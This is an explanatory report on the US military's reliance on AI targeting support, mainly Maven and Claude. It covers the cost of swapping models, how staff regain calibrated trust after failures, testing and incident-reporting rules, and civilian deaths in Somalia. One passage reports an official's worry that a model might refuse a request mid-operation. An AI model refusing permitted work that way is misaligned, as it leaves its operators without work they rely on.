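Some people close to the work dispute that replacing a model is slow. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American. The magazine's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the swap itself takes minutes, but retraining people takes much longer. Palantir describes its software as "model-agnostic", meaning customers can choose which language model it uses. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official and a researcher on automation bias, added that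 Claude sat "on top" of existing software, worked mostly like a chatbot and had no connection to weapons.

This argument is convincing if a second model already has approval and a connection to Palantir's software, since an engineer may then be able to select it in minutes. In March, however, Claude was the only such model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and Michael said connecting others took a lot of work. Kahn herself called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

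Prompts (written instructions) and workflows (series of automated steps) also tie users to a model. For example, a prompt might tell a model to read damage reports and list each building with its coordinates and a date, so that another program can map the buildings. A new model could give the coordinates in a different format or leave out a date. Staff will notice if the mapping program rejects the list, but they may not notice if it accepts the list and puts a building on the wrong street.

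Staff therefore have to test each workflow again. If a workflow has five steps and each has a 95% chance of working unchanged with the new model, the whole workflow has only a 77% chance. With 500 such workflows, staff would have to find and repair about 113.

Maven had many workflows of this kind. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported in March that developers had built some of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of their sources said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the software. Ordinary code that Claude had written would keep running without the model, but prompts written for Claude might not work well with another model. Developers also expected to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

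Users also need to adjust to a replacement model. Those who had worked with Claude for months had learned which questions it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. Users with the most elaborate workflows would have the most to relearn.

Opinions differ on whether the new models are better. In March a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Developers had updated the models in between, so both accounts could be right. But neither source gave an error rate, and a user who likes a model may check its output less carefully.

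### Fallback after Maven replaced the older tools

Staff who lose the language model still have Maven's map, data and planning tools, but if they lost Maven itself, they would need the older programs it replaced. Switching off old systems saves an armed force money but leaves it without a fallback if the new one is withdrawn.

The U.S. military keeps moving more work onto Maven. The Marine Corps now requires units to file situation reports through a new app in Maven, according to DefenseScoop. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, describes Maven as automating tasks that soldiers used to do on older systems such as the Command Post Computing Environment, and instructors are developing an eight-hour course for operators. Soldiers who learn these tasks only on Maven will not know how to do them without it.

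Doing the same amount of work by hand would also take far more people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as one of more than 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to CSIS. If the same ratio held in reverse, 20 people who lost Maven could do about 1% of their former work, though the real loss would depend on which tools remained. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data, which left 72 minutes of a 40-hour week for analysis.

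Losing only the language model would do less damage. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If those figures are right and the gains multiply, a team that handles 100 targets a day would manage 20 without the language model and two without computer vision as well. The team could handle its most important targets first but could not keep up the pace of the Iran campaign.

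The staff who turned to Excel in March could still do some of Claude's tasks by hand, about 16 months after Palantir announced that it would bring the model to classified networks. Their successors may not be able to. If posts last three years, everyone who did this work before Claude will have left by late 2027.

A faulty model is harder to withdraw when staff have lost their skill at the manual work. If that work took them 180 hours a day instead of the 120 in the earlier example, the break-even time would rise from 20 days to 80. At 200 hours or more, withdrawal would never save work.

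Regular practice can prevent some of this. One eight-hour drill a month without the model would take a 20-person cell 160 staff-hours. If drills kept the manual workload at 120 staff-hours a day, they would save 3,600 staff-hours during a 60-day withdrawal, about as much time as 22 months of drills would take. Counting staff-hours alone, the drills are worthwhile only if the cell expects a long withdrawal every two years or so. But they also prepare staff for a cyberattack and make it easier for them to respect a stopping threshold.

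The military can also lose access to a model at short notice for reasons unrelated to its performance. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how Michael realised after the January raid on Venezuela that the military depended on Claude and had no alternative if the software failed or refused a request mid-operation. In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to another Anthropic model during the supply chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

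Michael now wants several suppliers on the same terms. But a contract with a second supplier does not give staff a usable fallback if they have never worked with its model. Staff who give the second model a tenth of their routine work will find broken workflows and learn its typical errors before they have to depend on it.

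## Restoring trust to the right level after a failure

Once a headquarters has repaired or replaced a faulty model, its staff have to decide how far to rely on the new version. Some will accept every output because they have heard that developers fixed the fault. Others will check everything because they remember that the old version labelled lorries as missile launchers. Both groups may have misjudged how reliable the new version is.

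Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how often a system is right in the current situation. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) describes it as a balance between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. Accuracy varies by situation. If a model correctly labels 98% of objects in the desert but 83% in towns, an officer with calibrated trust checks far more of its outputs in towns.

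Lee and See write in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that trust guides reliance on a machine but does not completely determine it. An officer who distrusts a model may still use it because there is no time for an alternative. A commander who wants to know whether staff rely on a model too much or too little should therefore count how often they accept its wrong outputs and reject its right ones, rather than survey how they feel about it.

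A good accuracy record also restores trust only in a system's performance. Wood, drawing on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, distinguishes this from moral trust. A system might reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them without taking nearby civilians into account. Officers could trust it to find vehicles but not to recommend strikes.

### What distrust costs

People can die when staff trust a system too much and accept a mistaken target without checking it, but also when they trust it too little. Before the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

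An illustrative calculation shows the cost in more routine work. A system is right 90% of the time, and staff working alone are right 80% of the time. If staff override 40% of the outputs at random and use their own judgment instead, their overall accuracy is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86.

They make 28 errors in 200 decisions, eight more than if they had accepted every output. If each override takes ten minutes, they also spend more than 13 hours on overrides.

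If staff's doubts have nothing to do with where the system fails, the effect is the same as if they chose at random which decisions to override. Suppose 40 of the 200 decisions concern lorries seen from directly overhead. The system gets 16 of those wrong, but only four of the other 160. Staff who know this can override just the 40. If they are right 80% of the time on these lorries too, they make eight errors there and leave the system's four errors elsewhere.

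| What staff do | Overrides | Errors in 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every output | 0 | 20 |
| Override 40% at random | 80 | 28 |
| Override everything | 200 | 40 |
| Override only the overhead lorries | 40 | 12 |

Staff who know where a system fails do better with it than either the system or people do alone. If the system is opaque, they may not be able to learn where it fails. When they see one bad output, they cannot tell which others share its cause, so they have reason to doubt all of them.

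Overriding helps when the system has become less accurate than the people using it. If its accuracy falls to 70% in a new setting, overriding 40% of outputs at random prevents eight errors in 200 decisions instead of adding eight. Staff therefore need to know the system's current accuracy, because a habit of overriding it can change from harmful to useful as that accuracy falls.

### How people react when a machine errs

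Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. With help from an automated aid, the students judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, contained a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

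The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them. If a headquarters tells staff that the model makes errors on lorries seen from above, they may start using it again whether or not the repair has worked, so they need its error rate as well as the reason for its errors.

Financial incentives do not necessarily remove the aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), about 2,400 participants in five experiments forecast either business students' performance or the number of airline passengers who had departed from each US state. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts alongside the correct answers, while others saw a person's, both or neither.

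The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Those who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, although 83% of them saw it beat the person. Even participants who saw the model win chose it less often than those who had not seen it perform, though in one of the four experiments with this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

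The participants' confidence ratings suggest why. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one. Participants were also more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may be more averse to an algorithm that threatens to replace them, which could apply to some targeting analysts.

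*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. It notes that other writers cite the 2015 experiments as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although those experiments concern the effect of seeing an algorithm err. The paper's findings are compatible with the 2015 results, because people may trust a machine at first and turn away from it once they see a mistake, as the Fort Sill participants did.

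Participants in these experiments learned the right answers within minutes, but targeting staff often never do. A unit that hears of no errors may keep relying on a bad model, and one that has seen a single dramatic failure may abandon a good one, because their trust depends on which errors were discovered rather than how many the model made.

### Experiments and surveys with military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026) reports how soldiers reacted to a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when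 the strike was likely to cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is some of the best evidence available, because the participants were military personnel and the task was close to real targeting. But an approval rate does not show whether trust was calibrated, because rejecting a strike that would kill many civilians may be right even if the system has identified the target correctly. Closing the gap is an improvement only if the system's recommendations deserve as much trust as the officers'. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

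According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that searched databases for suspected combatants in Gaza, had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably incorrect and attribute the outcomes to the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If this is right, retraining operators would not have changed much, because they were applying the rules they had.

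In the West Point experiment described earlier, cadets identified aircraft with an adviser's help. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in training. Among comparable members of the public, the rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. These figures combine human and AI advisers. The results suggest that people with military training may use test results when given them, although the cadets also had more technical education and experience with AI than the public.

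The same experiment shows the difference between trust and reliance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did, which a commander could not have seen from the trust scores alone.

Surveys of serving officers measure their stated willingness to use AI. Paul Lushenko, a US Army War College scholar, randomly varied nine attributes of imaginary AI-enabled weapons and systems, including how forces would use them and who would oversee them (*Trust but verify*, Modern War Institute). The Brookings version of the article (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. Their trust depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and oversight.

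*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 study of strategic decisions that used a similar design. Officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges again based their trust on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. A headquarters that announces only a higher accuracy figure after a failure may therefore leave other concerns unanswered, such as who can stop the system. But the officers judged hypothetical systems, so the study did not test whether they would return to a system that had failed them.

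Research on public attitudes has a similar gap. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to using lethal force without human control. Such a survey can help explain public support, but it can't show how far a fatal error would reduce it.

### Whether trust comes back

Trust repair researchers study what a machine can do or display after a mistake to regain users' trust. Most of this work concerns robots and civilians, and it usually measures trust by questionnaire.

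*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment in which people worked with a robot on construction tasks. In a delivery task, their average trust score rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot succeeded. After it failed, apologised and showed a sad face, the score was 65.6. The researchers calculated that the apology had recovered 44% of the lost trust, which implies the score had fallen to about 57 before the apology. In a second task, the apology recovered 38%.

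Participants' trust therefore returned almost to its starting level after the delivery failure, but the robot's apology contained no evidence that it would do better next time. Such a recovery would be dangerous in targeting, because staff would rely more on a model that was just as likely to fail.

Kox and colleagues compared 64 civilians with 65 military participants. Everyone watched videos of two house searches in which a small drone flew ahead and reported whether it had detected danger. Only one of the two drones stated how certain it was. Halfway through each search, the drone gave wrong advice. It then expressed regret and explained the error to half the participants.

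Stating uncertainty raised trust in both groups. Among civilians, it also reduced the fall in trust after the wrong advice, and the apology helped trust recover. The researchers did not find either effect in the military group. They suggest that organisational culture may explain the difference, but with only 65 military participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. An apology that works on students or office staff may not work on soldiers.

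According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, apologies, explanations and promises restore less trust as failures accumulate, and a broken promise reduces trust more sharply than a failure after a simpler repair attempt. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which no strategy restored trust to its earlier level, though the robot kept failing, which may not have left enough time for trust to recover. Users who still distrust a system that keeps failing may be judging it correctly.

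*When Robots Say No* also describes a navigation experiment in which blaming an external cause repaired trust most effectively. This creates a bad incentive for vendors and program offices, because "the database was out of date" may restore trust in the software sooner than "we do not know why the model did this", whichever is true. The people who explain a failure to users should therefore have no stake in renewed use, or should at least have to show their evidence.

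### The price of proof

Staff can also regain trust by watching the repaired system succeed, but this takes many more successes than most people would expect. Suppose a commander wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. The commander needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which gives 299 straight successes.

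The number of straight successes staff need to rule out a given error rate is roughly three divided by that rate, or about 60 for a rate of 5% and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

After one error, staff can still show that the model meets the standard if they find no others, but they need 473 verified outputs in total instead of 299. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of producing 299 outputs without a mistake. A commander who treats the first error as proof that the repair failed will therefore often reject models that meet the standard.

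If each check takes two hours of drone time, 299 checks take almost 600 drone-hours. If staff can verify only one output in 20, the system will produce about 6,000 outputs before they finish. Individual analysts learn even more slowly. One who finds out whether five outputs a week were correct needs 60 weeks to reach 299. The results also apply only to the model version and conditions tested, so a substantial update or a move from desert to towns may require staff to start again.

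A 1% standard is not right for every task. The system in the earlier example was right 90% of the time and could not realistically meet that standard, yet it was more accurate than the staff it helped, who were right 80% of the time. The staff would need only about 83 verified outcomes to show this, using the formula from the earlier audit example. Beating the staff may be a sensible standard for deciding which pictures an analyst opens first, but it is far too low for deciding which buildings to strike without further checks.

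Staff cannot collect this kind of proof for plans or for predictions of an enemy's intentions, because they may never learn the right answer. Pfaff would have commanders reassess in each planning cycle whether staff and software together still understand the situation, so certifying a model once would not be enough.

The 299 successes justify more trust, but they could also lead staff to stop checking the system's output, since people are more prone to automation bias when a system is always highly accurate. The exercises with planted errors described earlier would show whether staff had stopped checking.

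### A procedure for bringing a system back

The experiments support a procedure with five steps, although they tested the ideas separately and mostly outside the armed forces.

The headquarters should first explain in detail what caused the failure. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes earlier research in which specific explanations restored trust better than generic ones. Staff know what to check if they read that "the model mistakes long lorries for launchers in images taken from directly overhead", but not if they read only that "we have addressed a performance issue". If investigators have not found the cause, the headquarters should say so and list what they have ruled out. It should not promise that the fault will never recur, because a broken promise can badly damage trust.

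Officers then state where staff may use the system. For the lorry model, they might allow vehicle detection from slanting angles, require a second source for overhead pictures, and prohibit its use in snow until someone has tested it there. The software should display the relevant restriction next to the output, since analysts may not remember a memo. It can also display the model's confidence scores, provided testers have checked them under current conditions.

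Retraining comes next, and it should address both accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones. If an exercise contains only wrong outputs, staff can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. A better exercise might mix 20 wrong outputs with 80 right ones and report separately how many wrong outputs each person accepted and how many right ones they rejected. Trainers should choose examples that staff can check, including some from the conditions in which the model failed.

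Giving users some control may also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. For example, an analyst could adjust the number of vehicles the system reports in an image. But greater willingness to use a system is not evidence that it is more accurate. The software should record both the original output and the correction, so that auditors can compare them with the truth.

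The fourth step is to reintroduce the system one task at a time, starting with tasks where errors are easy to notice and do little harm. The lorry model might first count vehicles at a friendly depot, where staff can check the total the same day. It could then sort pictures for analysts, and only later suggest candidates for target development. At each stage, staff can record their own judgment before they see the output, so that commanders can compare the two. Each new task needs its own test, because a model's good record at counting vehicles is weak evidence that it can identify launchers.

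This caution takes time. If each of five tasks needed 299 verified successes, staff would have to check 1,495 outputs, and the last task might be delayed for months. A commander could set a lower standard for the first two tasks and save most of the checks for tasks that can lead to a strike.

Finally, the headquarters should report the results to users, including the errors. A short notice could give the number of verified outputs, the share that were wrong in each setting, and how well staff did on the same cases without the model. The cadets' response to information about testing is encouraging, but many participants in the forecasting experiments avoided the model even after seeing it perform better. They had seen only 10 or 15 forecasts, one at a time, so a summary of several hundred cases might work better. The headquarters can test this by checking whether staff accept fewer wrong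 outputs and reject fewer right ones after they receive the summary.

A command can share a model's performance results with its users without making them public. Some error rates would help an enemy, who could park launchers where the model performs worst. But the people who rely on the model's outputs need those figures. If a command classifies them too highly for its own analysts to see, the analysts have to guess how reliable the outputs are.

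### Whether users can learn a system as handlers learn a dog

Wood, who proposes that people act as handlers of opaque AI as an alternative to demanding explanations, argues that trust comes more from familiarity than from technical knowledge. Pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, and tank commanders may sense that something is wrong with a vehicle before they can say what. In his view, handlers need a similar feel for when an AI system is likely to err.

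To develop it, handlers would work with the system from the beginning. They would see its training data and early mistakes, and try to trick or break it. After a deployment, they would help technicians find faults, learn what had changed, and have a say in any retraining. This would address a weakness of ordinary software updates, in which users receive a new version with a short note and have to discover for themselves what changed.

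Wood did not test his argument experimentally, and the available evidence only partly supports it. Becoming more familiar with a model led participants in the forecasting experiments to make worse choices. But they saw at most 15 forecasts and nobody taught them when the model failed, so they had much less preparation than a handler would. The Fort Sill studies are closer to his proposal, since explaining why the aid might err restored reliance. They also show its danger, because people who felt they understood the aid trusted it even when they should not have.

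The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. A dog's handler can usually find out within minutes whether the animal has detected explosives, but an analyst may never find out whether a building held missiles. Months of experience can then make the analyst more confident without making them more skilled. An analyst who sees five verified outputs a week would see only 40 in eight weeks. If the model fails on 5% of outputs, about two of those 40 would be failures, which is too few to learn a pattern, and developers might have replaced the model by then.

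Wood acknowledges that his argument has limits. A dog's mistake often has a cause specific to the moment, such as fear, whereas an AI system's mistake may be a sign of a wider fault. Handlers may also become attached to their machines. He cites a soldier who brought a broken bomb-disposal robot to a repair shop in tears, and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. A handler this attached might be slow to report that a model has got worse.

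The proposal is more practical for testing than for daily use. A small group in each command could spend a week with every new version, running it on several hundred pictures whose contents they already know. They would see more confirmed errors in that week than most analysts see in a year, and could look for patterns such as the overhead lorries. They could not realistically attend the original training of a commercial language model, but they could still try to make the finished product fail on their own workflows.

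Maven has more than 100,000 users, and most of them will never have this experience. They would depend on the handlers to tell them what had changed and which outputs to check. The handlers would need the authority to restrict a model when they found a fault, and someone else should audit their results in case they had become too attached to the model.

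## Testing rules, incident reporting and the case for speed

A handler who finds a fault in a model can restrict its use only if a rule grants that power. As of late 2026, US rules on testing and human judgment apply mainly to weapons, and Maven is not a weapon. Congress is considering broader rules, while the President and the Defense Secretary have ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

### US rules in force

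The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before the department builds and fields them, and it requires weapons to allow people "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never been clearly defined. According to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), there is also no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

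Maven passes targets to people who control separate weapons, so it probably falls outside the directive, even if the missile used to strike a target it proposed is covered. On 21 November, governments at a UN conference agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. But the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which excludes Maven, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept.

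Federal law goes further in one respect. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it already uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The assessments should cover decision-support systems, but the Pentagon has to write the framework that it will then apply to itself.

The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy*, published in January 2026, aims to make the armed forces "AI-first". As Kane and Chaudhry (2026) explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the strategy requires the department to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by law.

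On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that it orders a sweeping revision of Biden-era safeguards. The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, but there is no public sign that it has done so. One of the memorandum's four pillars is "assurance", or making sure that AI is reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to do this work and directs no money to it.

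The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether military systems work under realistic conditions. It is the office best placed to test these AI tools, but it is shrinking. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number, and the latest Pentagon budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Maven's new status as a permanent program secures its place in the budget, but there appears to be no published error rate that it has to meet.

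### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft would put the human-judgment requirement into law and set criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The testing office would have to confirm that systems work against an enemy who adapts. This would be a large new task for the office, which may lose most of its budget.

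The committee also adopted a provision from Senator Mark Kelly that would turn Directive 3000.09 into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the provision, if it survives, would effectively override the President's order to revise the directive. Kelly voted against the bill, partly because of its $1.15 trillion cost.

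Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon operates, which is broad enough to include Maven. But part of the bill concerns a person's ability to stop "the use of force by the system", and Maven does not use force. A headquarters could argue that it already complies because an officer approves every strike. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a September congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. For decision support, a record of how the software chose a target would be more useful than another approval step.

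The House Armed Services Committee's cyber subcommittee instead proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which is Section 1501 of the committee's text. According to MeriTalk, the program would cover AI systems across the department, from development to daily operation. A wrong label in a target folder would therefore be as reportable as a fault in a drone. The proposal also includes a framework for approving and deploying new models faster.

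A less prominent Senate provision would shift the burden of proof to contractors, requiring them to justify restrictions on technical data, according to a summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee. This might make it easier for a military unit to get the vendor records it needs to trace a fault.

These committee drafts bind the Pentagon only if their provisions become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still a bill in its 8 December text, includes sections on the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports, a repository for test data, and an alternative testing route for some programs.

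### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies to AI throughout the department, including decision support as well as weapons. It makes named senior officers in each defence organisation responsible for how that organisation uses AI, so a user who finds a fault should know whom to tell.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles of responsible use, including reliability and "explainability and traceability". The principles also cover decision support, but they are general, and each member country decides how to apply them. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. If an error passes from a US system to an allied one, the two headquarters may have different duties to report it.

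### The case for speed

Supporters of rapid adoption argue that delay also does harm, because a force that waits a year for a better tool must use a worse one in the meantime, and its enemies may not wait. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the Pentagon's methods but agree that many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago. They also argue that military advantage depends on using a technology widely across a force, which takes more than a handful of early adopters.

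Supporters also expect AI to make strikes more accurate. In an interview reposted by techyes, Katrina Manson said that many operators behind Maven wanted to save American lives and reduce harm to civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed civilians less often, they also succeeded more often. If software halved misidentifications, cases of civilian harm would fall by a quarter for the same number of strikes. But if the software also helped forces strike more targets, a one-third increase in strikes would cancel the gain, and doubling strikes would raise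 cases to 50% above the original level.

The best-supported argument for speed is that using a system reveals faults that do not show up in laboratory tests, such as Maven's trouble with changing weather. Developers can test only for the problems they think of.

But testing can also reveal such faults before anyone's life depends on the system. Crootof describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the system failed to detect them.

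A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a new tool would save two lives a month and testing would delay it by three months, at a cost of six lives. Suppose also that the tool might have a hidden fault that would kill 150 people, and that testing would catch the fault 60% of the time. Testing saves more lives than it costs if the chance of such a fault is greater than

6 / (150 × 0.6) ≈ 7%.

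Nobody has measured this chance for Maven or the language models inside it. Commanders can also limit the drawbacks of testing by using the tool for supply planning or sorting pictures in the meantime.

### Why errors found in use cost more

If testers find that a model mislabels lorries, developers can repair it before anyone relies on its output. If staff find the same fault during a war, they also have to review everything based on that output and do the work another way until the repair is ready. In the earlier example, the review took 32 hours for one false record.

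Using a system is also an unreliable way to find its faults, because people tend to notice obvious errors and miss plausible ones in old target folders.

The 30-day deadline leaves little time for testing. If each of the 299 checks in the earlier example takes two staff-hours, testing a model on one task takes about 600 hours, or three and a half people working full-time for 30 days. Testing it on 20 different tasks would take 70 people. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight. If all eight released a new model in the same month, testing each model on 20 tasks would take about 560 people in total.

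Automated tests could greatly reduce that number. When testers already know the answers, a computer can mark thousands of outputs in an hour, and testers can reuse the same questions for every model. They still need new, verified examples from the places where forces are fighting, and each one takes two hours. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has added suppliers without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities.

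They also argue that rushed testing can slow adoption. If nobody has identified how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. The department itself missed a July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and, by mid-August, had not commented on their status.

### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

Little public evidence supports the claim that AI reduces civilian harm. In a November 2026 analysis for The Intercept and Airwars, Shabibi looked for evidence from Somalia, where Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes since 2007. The analysis compares the two years before US forces introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017 with the two years after. The figures below are as reported in Bot Mutiny, and deaths per strike are calculated from them.

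| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

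The change in the last row of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. The two rates are one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31). If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time.

The analysis cannot show that Maven caused the increase, and does not claim to. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths even without AI.

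It is also unclear how much staff used Maven at first, since its early users in Somalia soon gave up on the algorithms. According to Manson's book, the first models were at times less than 10% accurate in new terrain. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers had trained them on drone footage from there.

Researchers should not simply subtract the effect of the extra strikes, because finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes. If the software made the extra strikes possible, the deaths they caused are part of its effect, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before.

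A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same period and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon has the records for this, and even its statements about individual strikes are hard to reconcile. Maven reportedly helped find targets for the 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, but a military spokesperson told Airwars that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process".

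The analysis does support the narrower conclusion that no public evidence shows Maven made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians. Those who say AI reduces harm have better access to the data, so it is reasonable to expect them to produce it.

### The argument that command is at fault

Crootof argues that blaming AI for strikes like the one on the Minab school would be a mistake. US forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. In both cases, she writes, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation that the target was legitimate. She blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, which it could improve with tools it already has. AI makes the quality of that process more important because it can spread old errors faster and add new ones.

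This fits what is known about Minab. A recognition model could have passed every test in the Senate draft, and the school would still have been listed as part of a naval base. A rule against strikes based on old records would have helped more.

Command and technology are harder to separate in other respects. Commanders decide how fast to work, but the software determines how fast they can work. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, blames both the people who failed to update a database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". Klare similarly reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. That would be a failure of command that depended on the use of AI to produce the list.

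If commanders take all the blame, a faulty model may also stay in use. An officer who loses a job over a wrong label will be replaced by one who sees the same label. Crootof notes that the government protects military contractors from product liability, so suppliers have limited reason to volunteer information. She does not think private companies should be expected to guard against misuse of military AI. She proposes compensation for civilians harmed by accidents, which would give governments a financial reason to prevent such accidents.

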